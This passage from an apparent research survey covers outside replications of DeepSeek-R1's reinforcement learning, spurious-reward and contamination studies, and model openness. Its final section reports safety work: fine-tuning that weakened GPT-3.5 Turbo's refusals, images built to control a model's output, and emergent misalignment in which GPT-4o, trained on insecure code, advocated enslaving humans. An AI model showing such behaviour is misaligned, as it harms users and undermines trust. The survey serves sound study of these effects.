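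LIMO and s1 surprisingly reached about 57% with a thousand training examples or fewer. Choosing those examples took a lot of work, since LIMO's team started from tens of millions of problems and the s1 team from 59,000. The most likely explanation is that the Qwen model had already learned most of the mathematics, and the examples mainly taught it to reason at length. Light-R1 still scored 16 points higher, so the larger datasets did help.

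Nearly all these projects depended on R1's weights. Anyone could run the model to produce solutions, and the MIT licence let them train on the results. (LIMO also used solutions from human experts and other models.) OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so nobody could have built a comparable dataset from o1. These projects confirm that R1's answers are good training data, but they don't test whether other groups can reproduce the reinforcement learning that R1 had already been through.

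### Repeating the reinforcement learning

TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, was among the first attempts to replicate R1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites it with the date 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release. According to Ji and colleagues, the Berkeley group trained a 3B model on arithmetic and logic puzzles for less than $30, and the model began to correct its own work. The puzzles were easy, but the demonstration meant that a student could observe the effect at home.

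A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology then trained a 7B maths model on only 8,000 problems, in a project called SimpleRL. The group's later paper, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), extended the work to other open base models. Larger replication attempts used Qwen2.5-32B, the base model on which DeepSeek had run its own smaller reinforcement learning experiment, so they had a published score to beat.

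| Project | Starting model | Algorithm | Scale of the training | AIME 2024 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | Under $30 | Puzzles only |
| SimpleRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PPO | 8,000 problems | 36.7 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dr. GRPO | 27 hours on eight A100 chips | 43.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | PPO | 129,000 problems, 1,200 steps | 48.1 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO | 17,000 problems, about half of DeepSeek's steps | 50 |
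| DeepSeek's own 32B run | Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO | More than 10,000 steps | 47.0 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the three-point difference between DAPO and DeepSeek amounts to about one problem, and the three 32B results are best treated as a tie.

Open-Reasoner-Zero came from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) emphasize that they needed a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but the amount of work in a step varies. Each of their steps used 64 answers per question for 128 questions, or 8,192 answers, for a total of about 9.8 million. If DeepSeek's 32B run used 512 answers a step, as R1-Zero did, its 10,000 steps used about 5.1 million. Open-Reasoner-Zero may therefore have needed more computation than DeepSeek's run.

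Hu and colleagues used ordinary PPO, with its value model, instead of GRPO. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and dropped both the format reward and the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The important PPO setting was λ, which controls how much of the final reward reaches earlier tokens. At a common value of 0.95, the weight shrinks by 5% with each token, so a token 100 places before the end receives 0.6% of the signal, and the early reasoning in a long answer receives practically nothing. Hu and colleagues set λ to 1, so every token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that point. DeepSeek had similarly found that PPO came close to GRPO after tuning. VAPO, a later PPO variant from ByteDance, reached 60.4%, the survey's highest score for reinforcement learning from the same base model. GRPO therefore isn't essential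 for this kind of training, though it takes less compute.

Several groups also tested how much reinforcement learning could improve the distilled models, which had already learned from R1. DeepSeek had left this question to others. The DeepScaleR project raised the 1.5B model from 28.9% to 43.1% on AIME 2024 using 40,000 problems. Skywork, another Chinese developer, raised the 32B model from 72.6% to 79.7%, practically the same as R1's own score.

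### Dr. GRPO and the length of wrong answers

GRPO has a flaw that took other researchers two months to describe. In the version that Shao and colleagues published, the program divides each answer's total by its number of tokens. In the earlier example, with two correct answers out of eight, the push on each token is:

| Answer | Advantage | Per token, if 1,000 tokens long | Per token, if 4,000 tokens long |
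| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.00173 | +0.00043 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.00058 | −0.00014 |

Training penalizes a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens a quarter as much per token as a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. It therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, but favours short correct answers over long ones. Most answers to hard problems are wrong, so those answers tend to get longer.

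Liu and colleagues, mainly at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore, call their correction Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It divides by the same constant for every answer, such as the maximum permitted length, so that a token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty however long the answer is. It also omits the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

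They compared the two algorithms on a 1.5B Qwen model. Answers grew longer at first with both, and with GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely stopped this and made wrong answers much shorter in tests, without losing accuracy. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and wrong answers, which fits the same explanation.

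Many readers took R1-Zero's lengthening answers as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that a training formula that divides by length may account for part of the growth. The formula in the R1 papers doesn't divide by length, but DeepSeek hasn't published its training code, so outsiders can't tell whether R1-Zero had this problem.

Liu and colleagues also found the division by response length in the PPO code of three popular training libraries, TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and in the code of SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every chunk of text has the same length. Several groups had reported that their models' answers grew longer, as R1-Zero's had, even with a different algorithm. Because their code shared the same bias, their agreement on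 this point is weaker evidence than it seemed.

### DAPO's four changes

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) in March 2025, eight weeks after R1. They first ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and reached only 30% on AIME 2024, against DeepSeek's 47%. They concluded that the R1 preprint had probably left out important details, and proposed a four-part remedy.

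The first change, Clip-Higher, loosens the upper limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its limit would be 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1. Training therefore reinforces tokens the model already favors and rarely promotes unlikely ones. The answers to a question become nearly identical, a problem called entropy collapse. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2.

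Six months later, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that it had set its own clipping limit to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, which would let the same token's probability rise to 0.11. Clip-Higher may therefore have partly recovered a setting DeepSeek had not yet published.

The second change, dynamic sampling, deals with groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong. These groups give GRPO no training signal, and they become more common as the model improves, so less of each batch is useful. DAPO discards them and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Ji and colleagues found something similar when they chose problems by difficulty. Their 1.5B model learned best from problems it solved some of the time, and worse from a set of mostly very hard ones.

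The third change is to average the loss over all the tokens in a group instead of first averaging within each answer. Every token then has the same weight, which removes the length bias much as Dr. GRPO does.

The fourth change concerns answers cut off at the length limit, which a program would normally mark as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first tried ignoring these answers, then added a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

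They added the changes one at a time:

| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring unfinished answers | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

The largest gain came from dynamic sampling, but the individual gains might have been different if the changes had been added in another order. Gains of one or two points are also too small to trust on a 30-problem test, even with 32 attempts at each problem. The total gain of 20 points is much more convincing.

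Yu and colleagues worked on the problems as well as the algorithm. Programs that check answers often misread complicated ones, so the team had a language model rewrite the questions to have whole-number answers. One problem's original answer was 11 − 2√6. The new version says the answer has the form *k* − *m*√*n* and asks for *k* + *m* + *n*, which is 19. The team published the resulting 17,000 problems along with the training code.

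### The standard deviation in all three algorithms

In July 2026, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, showed how the three algorithms are related. If $k$ of $G$ answers to a question are correct, and each reward is 1 or 0, the GRPO update from that question is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average change to the weights that would make the correct answers more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong answers. Their difference gives the direction of the update, and $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards, scales its size. Without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. For groups of eight:

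| Correct answers | GRPO multiplier, $\sigma$ | Dr. GRPO multiplier, $\sigma^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that GRPO gives very easy and very hard questions larger advantages than evenly split ones. The rare answer in a lopsided group does get a larger advantage, but in the table an evenly split question still has the largest multiplier. The division in GRPO only narrows the gap. A question with one success in eight gets 66% of the weight of an even split in GRPO and 44% in Dr. GRPO.

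DAPO keeps GRPO's multiplier but replaces the groups where it is zero. Bay and Yearick estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would have a multiplier of zero, so filling a batch would take nearly 1.8 times as many groups. Their result also helps in choosing the group size. A question the model solves half the time needs 11 answers to give 95% of the update expected from a very large group, but one it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

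The title overstates the result somewhat. The proof covers only right-or-wrong rewards and leaves out clipping, Dr. GRPO's length correction, and three of DAPO's four changes. The training run that tests the predictions uses 6,000 simulated questions, each with an adjustable chance of success, rather than a language model. In that simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled, so the division that Liu and colleagues call a bias may sometimes be useful.

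### ScaleRL and longer training runs

Most of these comparisons used short runs, and an algorithm that does well in a short run may do worse in a long one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this in a study led from Meta that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They measured how often a model solved 1,000 held-out maths problems as training went on, and fitted the curve

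$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

- $R(C)$ is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of computing $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that gives half the total gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Some changes raised the ceiling, while others mainly affected how fast the model approached it. Dividing by the question's standard deviation, by that of the whole batch, or not at all made almost no difference. This weakens the case for one of Dr. GRPO's two changes, though the comparison measured accuracy and not the length of wrong answers. The team had included DAPO's clipping rule in its starting recipe because it was so widely used, but the rule had a clearly lower ceiling than two newer ones, GSPO and CISPO. CISPO caps the weight of a token that passes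 the limit but still uses the token in training.

One of the largest improvements came from a software detail that could not be learned from DeepSeek's equations. To save time, laboratories use one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights. The two programs round their arithmetic differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the ratio in the GRPO formula. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision, a fix from the Chinese company MiniMax, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

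Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000 accurately. A small laboratory could in principle use the curve to judge an idea from a short run, but the fits start only after about 1,500 chip-hours. The whole Oat-Zero run took 216 chip-hours, on older chips.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that performance usually levels off too late for groups with limited compute to see it. It offers a simpler law, in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute, and finds that predictions are reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, but less reliable for coding and planning. The starting model also matters a lot. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added the ScaleRL results, the larger model in the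 ScaleRL study overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

### The training libraries

Most groups built on existing training software. Hugging Face had published TRL in 2020, and OpenRLHF and ByteDance's verl followed in 2024. These libraries coordinate the program that writes answers with the one that updates the weights, and copy the new weights to the first program after each update. StepFun adapted OpenRLHF for Open-Reasoner-Zero, and Yu and colleagues built DAPO on verl. Many projects also shared Math-Verify for checking answers. A group could often try a correction by changing a few lines of code. Ji and colleagues describe a version of GRPO from Fudan University with only 300 lines of core code, which is more useful for learning the method than for training a large model.

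DeepSeek published several of its software tools in the last week of February 2025. They included FlashMLA, which speeds up text generation, and DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices at low precision. DeepEP moves data between chips in mixture-of-experts models, DualPipe schedules training across many chips, and 3FS is a file system for large clusters. The releases did not include the reinforcement learning code for R1. The tools are mainly useful to companies that run very large models on Nvidia's data-centre chips, and much less useful to a university group training a 7B Qwen model.

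### How close the replications came to R1

None of the projects in the survey rebuilt R1. Those that ran reinforcement learning on a base model used different problems and models of at most 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. Open-R1 aimed to repeat every stage, but its results in the survey come from the distillation stage. *Ring-Zero* (2026) later applied R1-Zero-style training to a different model with a trillion parameters, more than R1-Zero has. The replications do show that online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works outside DeepSeek, with other people's code and problems. The evidence is strongest for maths and for Qwen models, which were already good at maths before this training.

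If DeepSeek had published nothing, outsiders might well have reached a similar method within months, though this is harder to establish. They would not have had R1's weights to learn from, and they might have been less confident that the method was worth the computing time. Yu and colleagues got 30% from plain GRPO, which suggests that the formula alone was not enough, and they closed the gap through their own experiments. Many of the ingredients were already public. The Allen Institute had used verifiable rewards in Tülu 3 in 2024. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group's average reward is equivalent, up to a constant, to RLOO, a method other researchers had described in 2019 and applied to language models in 2024. Moonshot AI published its own account of large-scale reinforcement learning, for its Kimi k1.5 model, in the same week as R1.

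## Controlled experiments on why the method works

The replications confirmed that online reinforcement learning raises maths scores, but they didn't explain why. The training might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Because Alibaba and Meta had published the weights of their base models, outsiders could repeat the training with one thing changed and compare each model before and after. However, most of these experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose training data is private, and this probably made some of the most surprising results misleading.

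### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tested whether the reward matters by replacing it with a useless one. (This is not the Shao who led the DeepSeekMath paper.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems five times, changing only the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

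| Reward | Which answers got a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Those that matched the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong | Those that matched a common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | About half, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any that put something in the answer box | 13.8 |

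Random rewards worked nearly three-quarters as well as correct ones. The team then trained eight other models the same way. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers. The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and the OLMo models improved clearly only with correct rewards.

Shao, Li and colleagues also tried two training methods recently proposed by other groups, one that uses a single training problem and one that uses majority votes in place of known answers. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the other models. Anyone who tested them only on Qwen, as many groups did, could easily have concluded that they work on models in general.

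The results also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. The AIME 2025 problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Code reasoning and low starting scores

To explain the gains, the team looked at how Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered. Before this training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python code. It had no means of running the code, so it wrote out a plausible result itself. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

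Random and wrong rewards pushed the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from words to code. Correct rewards also increased the use of code at first, but it declined as the model got better at answering in words. This suggests that correct rewards taught the model more than just to use code.

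Shao, Li and colleagues then changed the amount of code directly. When they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also repeated some of the training but gave no reward to answers containing code. The format reward then stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so code is only part of the explanation.

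Another part of the explanation is that the starting score was too low. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that a prompt unrelated to the question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for using starting scores that are too low. They argue that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt, which requires no training.

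### How a random reward can change a model

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so it is odd that they push the model in any consistent direction. Many of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, but this doesn't explain the effect, because GRPO also penalizes answers with below-average rewards, and when rewards are random, those answers are just as likely to be correct.

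The explanation that Shao, Li and colleagues propose is clipping, the limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. With $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ defined as in the GRPO formula, but for a single token, the average push on $\rho$ from random rewards is

$$G(\rho)=\begin{cases}+\mu & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

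where $\mu$ is a positive number. Between the limits, upward and downward pushes are equally common and cancel out. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below the lower limit it does the reverse.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2. If a token starts with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pushes the probability back if it crosses either one. If it starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never pushes the token down, but it still pushes it up whenever its probability falls below 0.68. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become even more likely.

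When Shao, Li and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although results varied a lot between runs and some runs improved by chance. The team offered clipping as a hypothesis in June 2025 and as the explanation in the revised paper of February 2026. The effect depends on the clipping limit. With the limit of 10 that DeepSeek used in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, a token that started with a probability of 0.85 could never reach either limit, so this bias should have been absent.

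### Test questions in Qwen's training data

Wu and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, agree that clipping strengthens what the model already tends to write. But they suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions during pretraining, and that random rewards mainly helped it recall the answers.

They couldn't search the training data, so they gave the models the first part of each test question and checked whether they could complete it word for word. From "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of a MATH-500 question about powers of 2 and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question. With the first 60% of each question, the models completed these shares exactly:

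| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It had probably seen the questions during training. It could not complete any question from the two tests that are newer than its release, which is consistent with contamination. But MinervaMath dates from 2022 and seems almost clean, so contamination doesn't appear to affect every old test.

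Much of the replication work after R1 measured Qwen models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Comparisons between algorithms on the same Qwen model are still useful, since every run started from a model that had seen the same leaked questions. It is harder to tell how much of the total gain on those tests came from the model getting better at mathematics.

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, to get a test that Qwen could not have seen. The answers are often long decimals, so they gave partial credit for close answers. Half the possible penalty depends on the absolute error and half on the relative error, each capped, so an answer that is off by 0.1 for a true value of 50 scores 1 − 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.949. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300.

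With correct rewards, the score rose steadily and eventually passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most a small gain on 5-step problems, which largely disappeared on 10-step problems. Reversing the rewards caused performance to collapse.

Wu and colleagues say this rules out the idea that random rewards work because Qwen is good at maths. The evidence is weaker than that, because the new test differs from MATH-500 in more than contamination. It uses long arithmetic instead of competition problems, and the rewards were graded instead of all-or-nothing. New competition problems in the style of MATH-500 would allow a cleaner comparison. AIME 2025 comes closer to this, and random rewards had little effect on scores there.

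Recall doesn't fully explain the results either. Shao, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was still accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it couldn't have done by remembering answers. When they reworded the questions more thoroughly, it stopped using code. Both explanations could be true if the pretraining text contained the test questions along with many worked Python solutions to similar problems. Alibaba could check this by searching that text.

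Other researchers have also had to work around the missing data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that none of its training datasets appear in the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math, and infers that they are probably not contaminated. A list of sources can't confirm this, because web pages often copy problems from elsewhere. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) uses the weights to find which layers change when random rewards turn a wrong answer into a correct one. It treats every such question as leaked, although the model could have got some right for other reasons.

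### Pass@k and the dispute over new abilities

Even with correct rewards and clean tests, a higher score doesn't show that the model can solve new kinds of problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving each model many attempts at every problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

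Suppose a test has two problems. The base model has a 5% chance of solving either one on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model has a 60% chance on the first problem and no chance on the second. The base model's expected pass@k is 1 − 0.95^*k*, and the trained model's is half of 1 − 0.4^*k*:

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 30 |
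| 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 64 | 50 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 |

The trained model does six times as well as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model does better with 20 attempts because it can still sometimes solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, found this pattern in real models. They could compare published base models with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and DAPO groups had already trained and released. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. DeepSeekMath had earlier reported something similar for one model on two tests.

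A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so the team checked the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one answer had correct reasoning. For the trained model, it was 23 out of 25. Programming tests are harder to pass by guessing, and they showed the same pattern. Contamination could also help a base model, since it may eventually reproduce a memorized solution. This is less of a concern for the programming results because many of the problems date from late 2024.

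Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was already relatively likely to write the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. As one model trained, its success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell. They tried six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, with very similar results. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because R1's answers contained methods that the smaller model didn't have.

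Reinforcement learning is still useful, because a person who asks a question usually wants one good answer, and 256 attempts are of little use without a way to tell which are correct. But the finding counts against the idea that the training produced new methods of reasoning, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters with the amounts of training that public projects could afford.

Several groups have since challenged the result. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), some studies found more benefit when they counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct, since a base model may reach more right answers through bad reasoning. Another study found that longer, carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model solves. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more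 training would change their result. They had found that using 32 answers per question instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

Cai and colleagues' experiments mostly support the original finding for standard reinforcement learning. Across five models and three maths tests, it lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Their explanation is that a model's answers to problems beyond its current ability are usually all wrong, so GRPO gets no training signal from them.

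Their alternative finds problems that the model rarely or never solves in 256 attempts, fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then runs GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Since the new methods came from a teacher, this shows that reinforcement learning can build on a little distillation, not that it can find such methods alone.

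Training harder on difficult problems may not be enough either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math models learned less from problems they rarely solved than from moderately difficult ones, and sometimes got worse. In one case, a model earned the reward for a geometry problem by writing only the answer, 40. Rewarding a lucky guess like this makes the model more likely to guess again.

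### What Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 add

Researchers can avoid some of the investigation that Qwen required by using models with public training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 3 in November 2024 with its weights, fine-tuning examples, reinforcement learning problems and training code. Outsiders can search the examples and problems for test questions, or repeat the later stages of training without one of the datasets. But Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1, and Meta has not published the pretraining data, so even if a search finds no test questions, the model may have seen some during pretraining.

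For OLMo 3, released in November 2025, Ai2 trained its own base model and published the pretraining text, the later training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can therefore check whether a test question appears in any of the training data before they credit a better score to reinforcement learning.

Public training data also lets researchers study where a behavior came from. Shao, Li and colleagues included the earlier OLMo 2 in their experiments partly for this reason. They could only conjecture that Qwen had learned to use code from its pretraining text, but anyone can count the maths solutions containing Python in OLMo 2's training data.

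OLMo can't directly explain Qwen's results because OLMo 2 didn't respond to random rewards in the same way. But researchers could use OLMo's published data and code to train two small models that differ only in whether the pretraining text included the test questions, then train both further with random rewards. If only the model that had seen the questions improved, that would be much stronger evidence for contamination than any test on Qwen. The same experiment with Python solutions in place of test questions would test the other explanation.

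### The Michaelov framework

Not every study needs this much openness. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that researchers should choose a model according to the claim they want to make. They describe three problems with closed models:

- **Versioning.** The developer can change or withdraw the model. On one test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between March and June 2023.
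- **Credit assignment.** The product may include hidden instructions, filters or web search, so outsiders can't tell which part produced a result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 19-point gain from an irrelevant prompt shows how much hidden instructions could matter.
- **Information restriction.** Users normally see only the text of the answer. They can't see the probabilities the model gave to other answers, or the numbers inside the network.

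A closed model is enough to show that some system can do a task, or to produce a proof that people can check. It may be the better choice for studying how a widely used product affects people. Michaelov and colleagues recommend open weights wherever possible for testing a model, comparing it with others, or explaining its behavior. They add that open weights aren't always enough to explain how a model works, and that studying the effects of training data often requires the data, checkpoints or both.

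The random-reward experiment makes several claims, and they need different amounts of openness:

| Claim | Type of claim | What researchers need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random rewards raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 | Evaluation | Qwen's weights |
| They help Qwen but not Llama | Comparison | Both models' weights |
| They help partly by making the model write more code | Explanation of behavior | Qwen's weights |
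| The model writes code because of its pretraining text | Effect of training data | Qwen's training data, and preferably checkpoints |
| The gain comes from recalling leaked questions | Effect of training data | Qwen's training data |

The first three claims are well supported because other groups could download the models and rerun the training, as Wu and colleagues did for the first two. The last two are still in dispute, and Alibaba has the data that would settle them. Until outsiders have such data, an easy precaution is to train with random rewards as a control. *Spurious Rewards* recommends this, along with testing several model families. If a new method barely beats random rewards, its score is weak evidence that the method works.

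## Safety and interpretability research outside the laboratories

Safety researchers study how models come to behave badly and how to prevent it. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. Many of these researchers work at universities and small non-profits and can't see inside the strongest closed models. They can send prompts to a closed model and sometimes pay its developer to fine-tune it, but most other experiments require the model's weights.

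### What researchers do with weights

The best evidence on how researchers use weights comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The study started with eight families of open-weight models released between 2019 and April 2024, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and two generations of Qwen. For each family, it reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract, and kept those whose research required the weights. This left 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates. The comparison group was 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and eight that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.

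They sorted the work into eight uses:

| Use | What the researchers do | Does it need weights? | Share of the 258 papers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on a smaller dataset | Mostly | 67 |
| Examination | Study the model's internal numbers and structure | Mostly | 27 |
| Compression | Shrink the model so that it runs on less hardware | Yes | 27 |
| Modification | Change the model in some other way, such as editing a layer | Yes | 16 |
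| Continued pretraining | Train the model on a large body of new text | Yes | 8 |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a language model to an image model | Yes | 8 |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how the model runs on particular chips | Yes | 1 |
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the answers | No | Not counted |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers involve several uses. All 129 GPT-4 and Claude 3 papers relied on prompting. None involved fine-tuning, so Miller and colleagues had to search separately for papers that did, and found eight.

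Fine-tuning mostly requires access to a model's weights, but some developers sell it as a service. In June 2025, users of OpenAI's service could upload up to 512 megabytes of data, choose from three training methods and adjust a few settings. They could see how the training loss and accuracy changed, but nothing inside the model. One group used such a service to show that a handful of harmful examples could weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Other safety work in the sample required more access than such a service allows. Researchers in Singapore found a few layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical for refusing harmful requests, and edited them to make the models harder to trick. Another group used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time.

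The percentages don't show how much AI research needs model weights, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model. They also missed papers that used a model without naming it in the title or abstract, and all work that companies kept private. Their cut-off excludes DeepSeek-R1. None of the eight model families came with its pretraining data, so the sample provides little evidence about research that depends on such data. Universities contributed to 87% of the papers, but they also publish more than companies do.

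The uses that require access to a model's weights can also change. Miller and colleagues counted direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, as one of these uses, but OpenAI added it to its service while they were still working on the study.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and Qwen

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues, a group led from the non-profit Truthful AI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for ordinary programming help and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw, such as one that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. The group then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers advocated enslaving humans or gave malicious advice. The group named this effect emergent misalignment.

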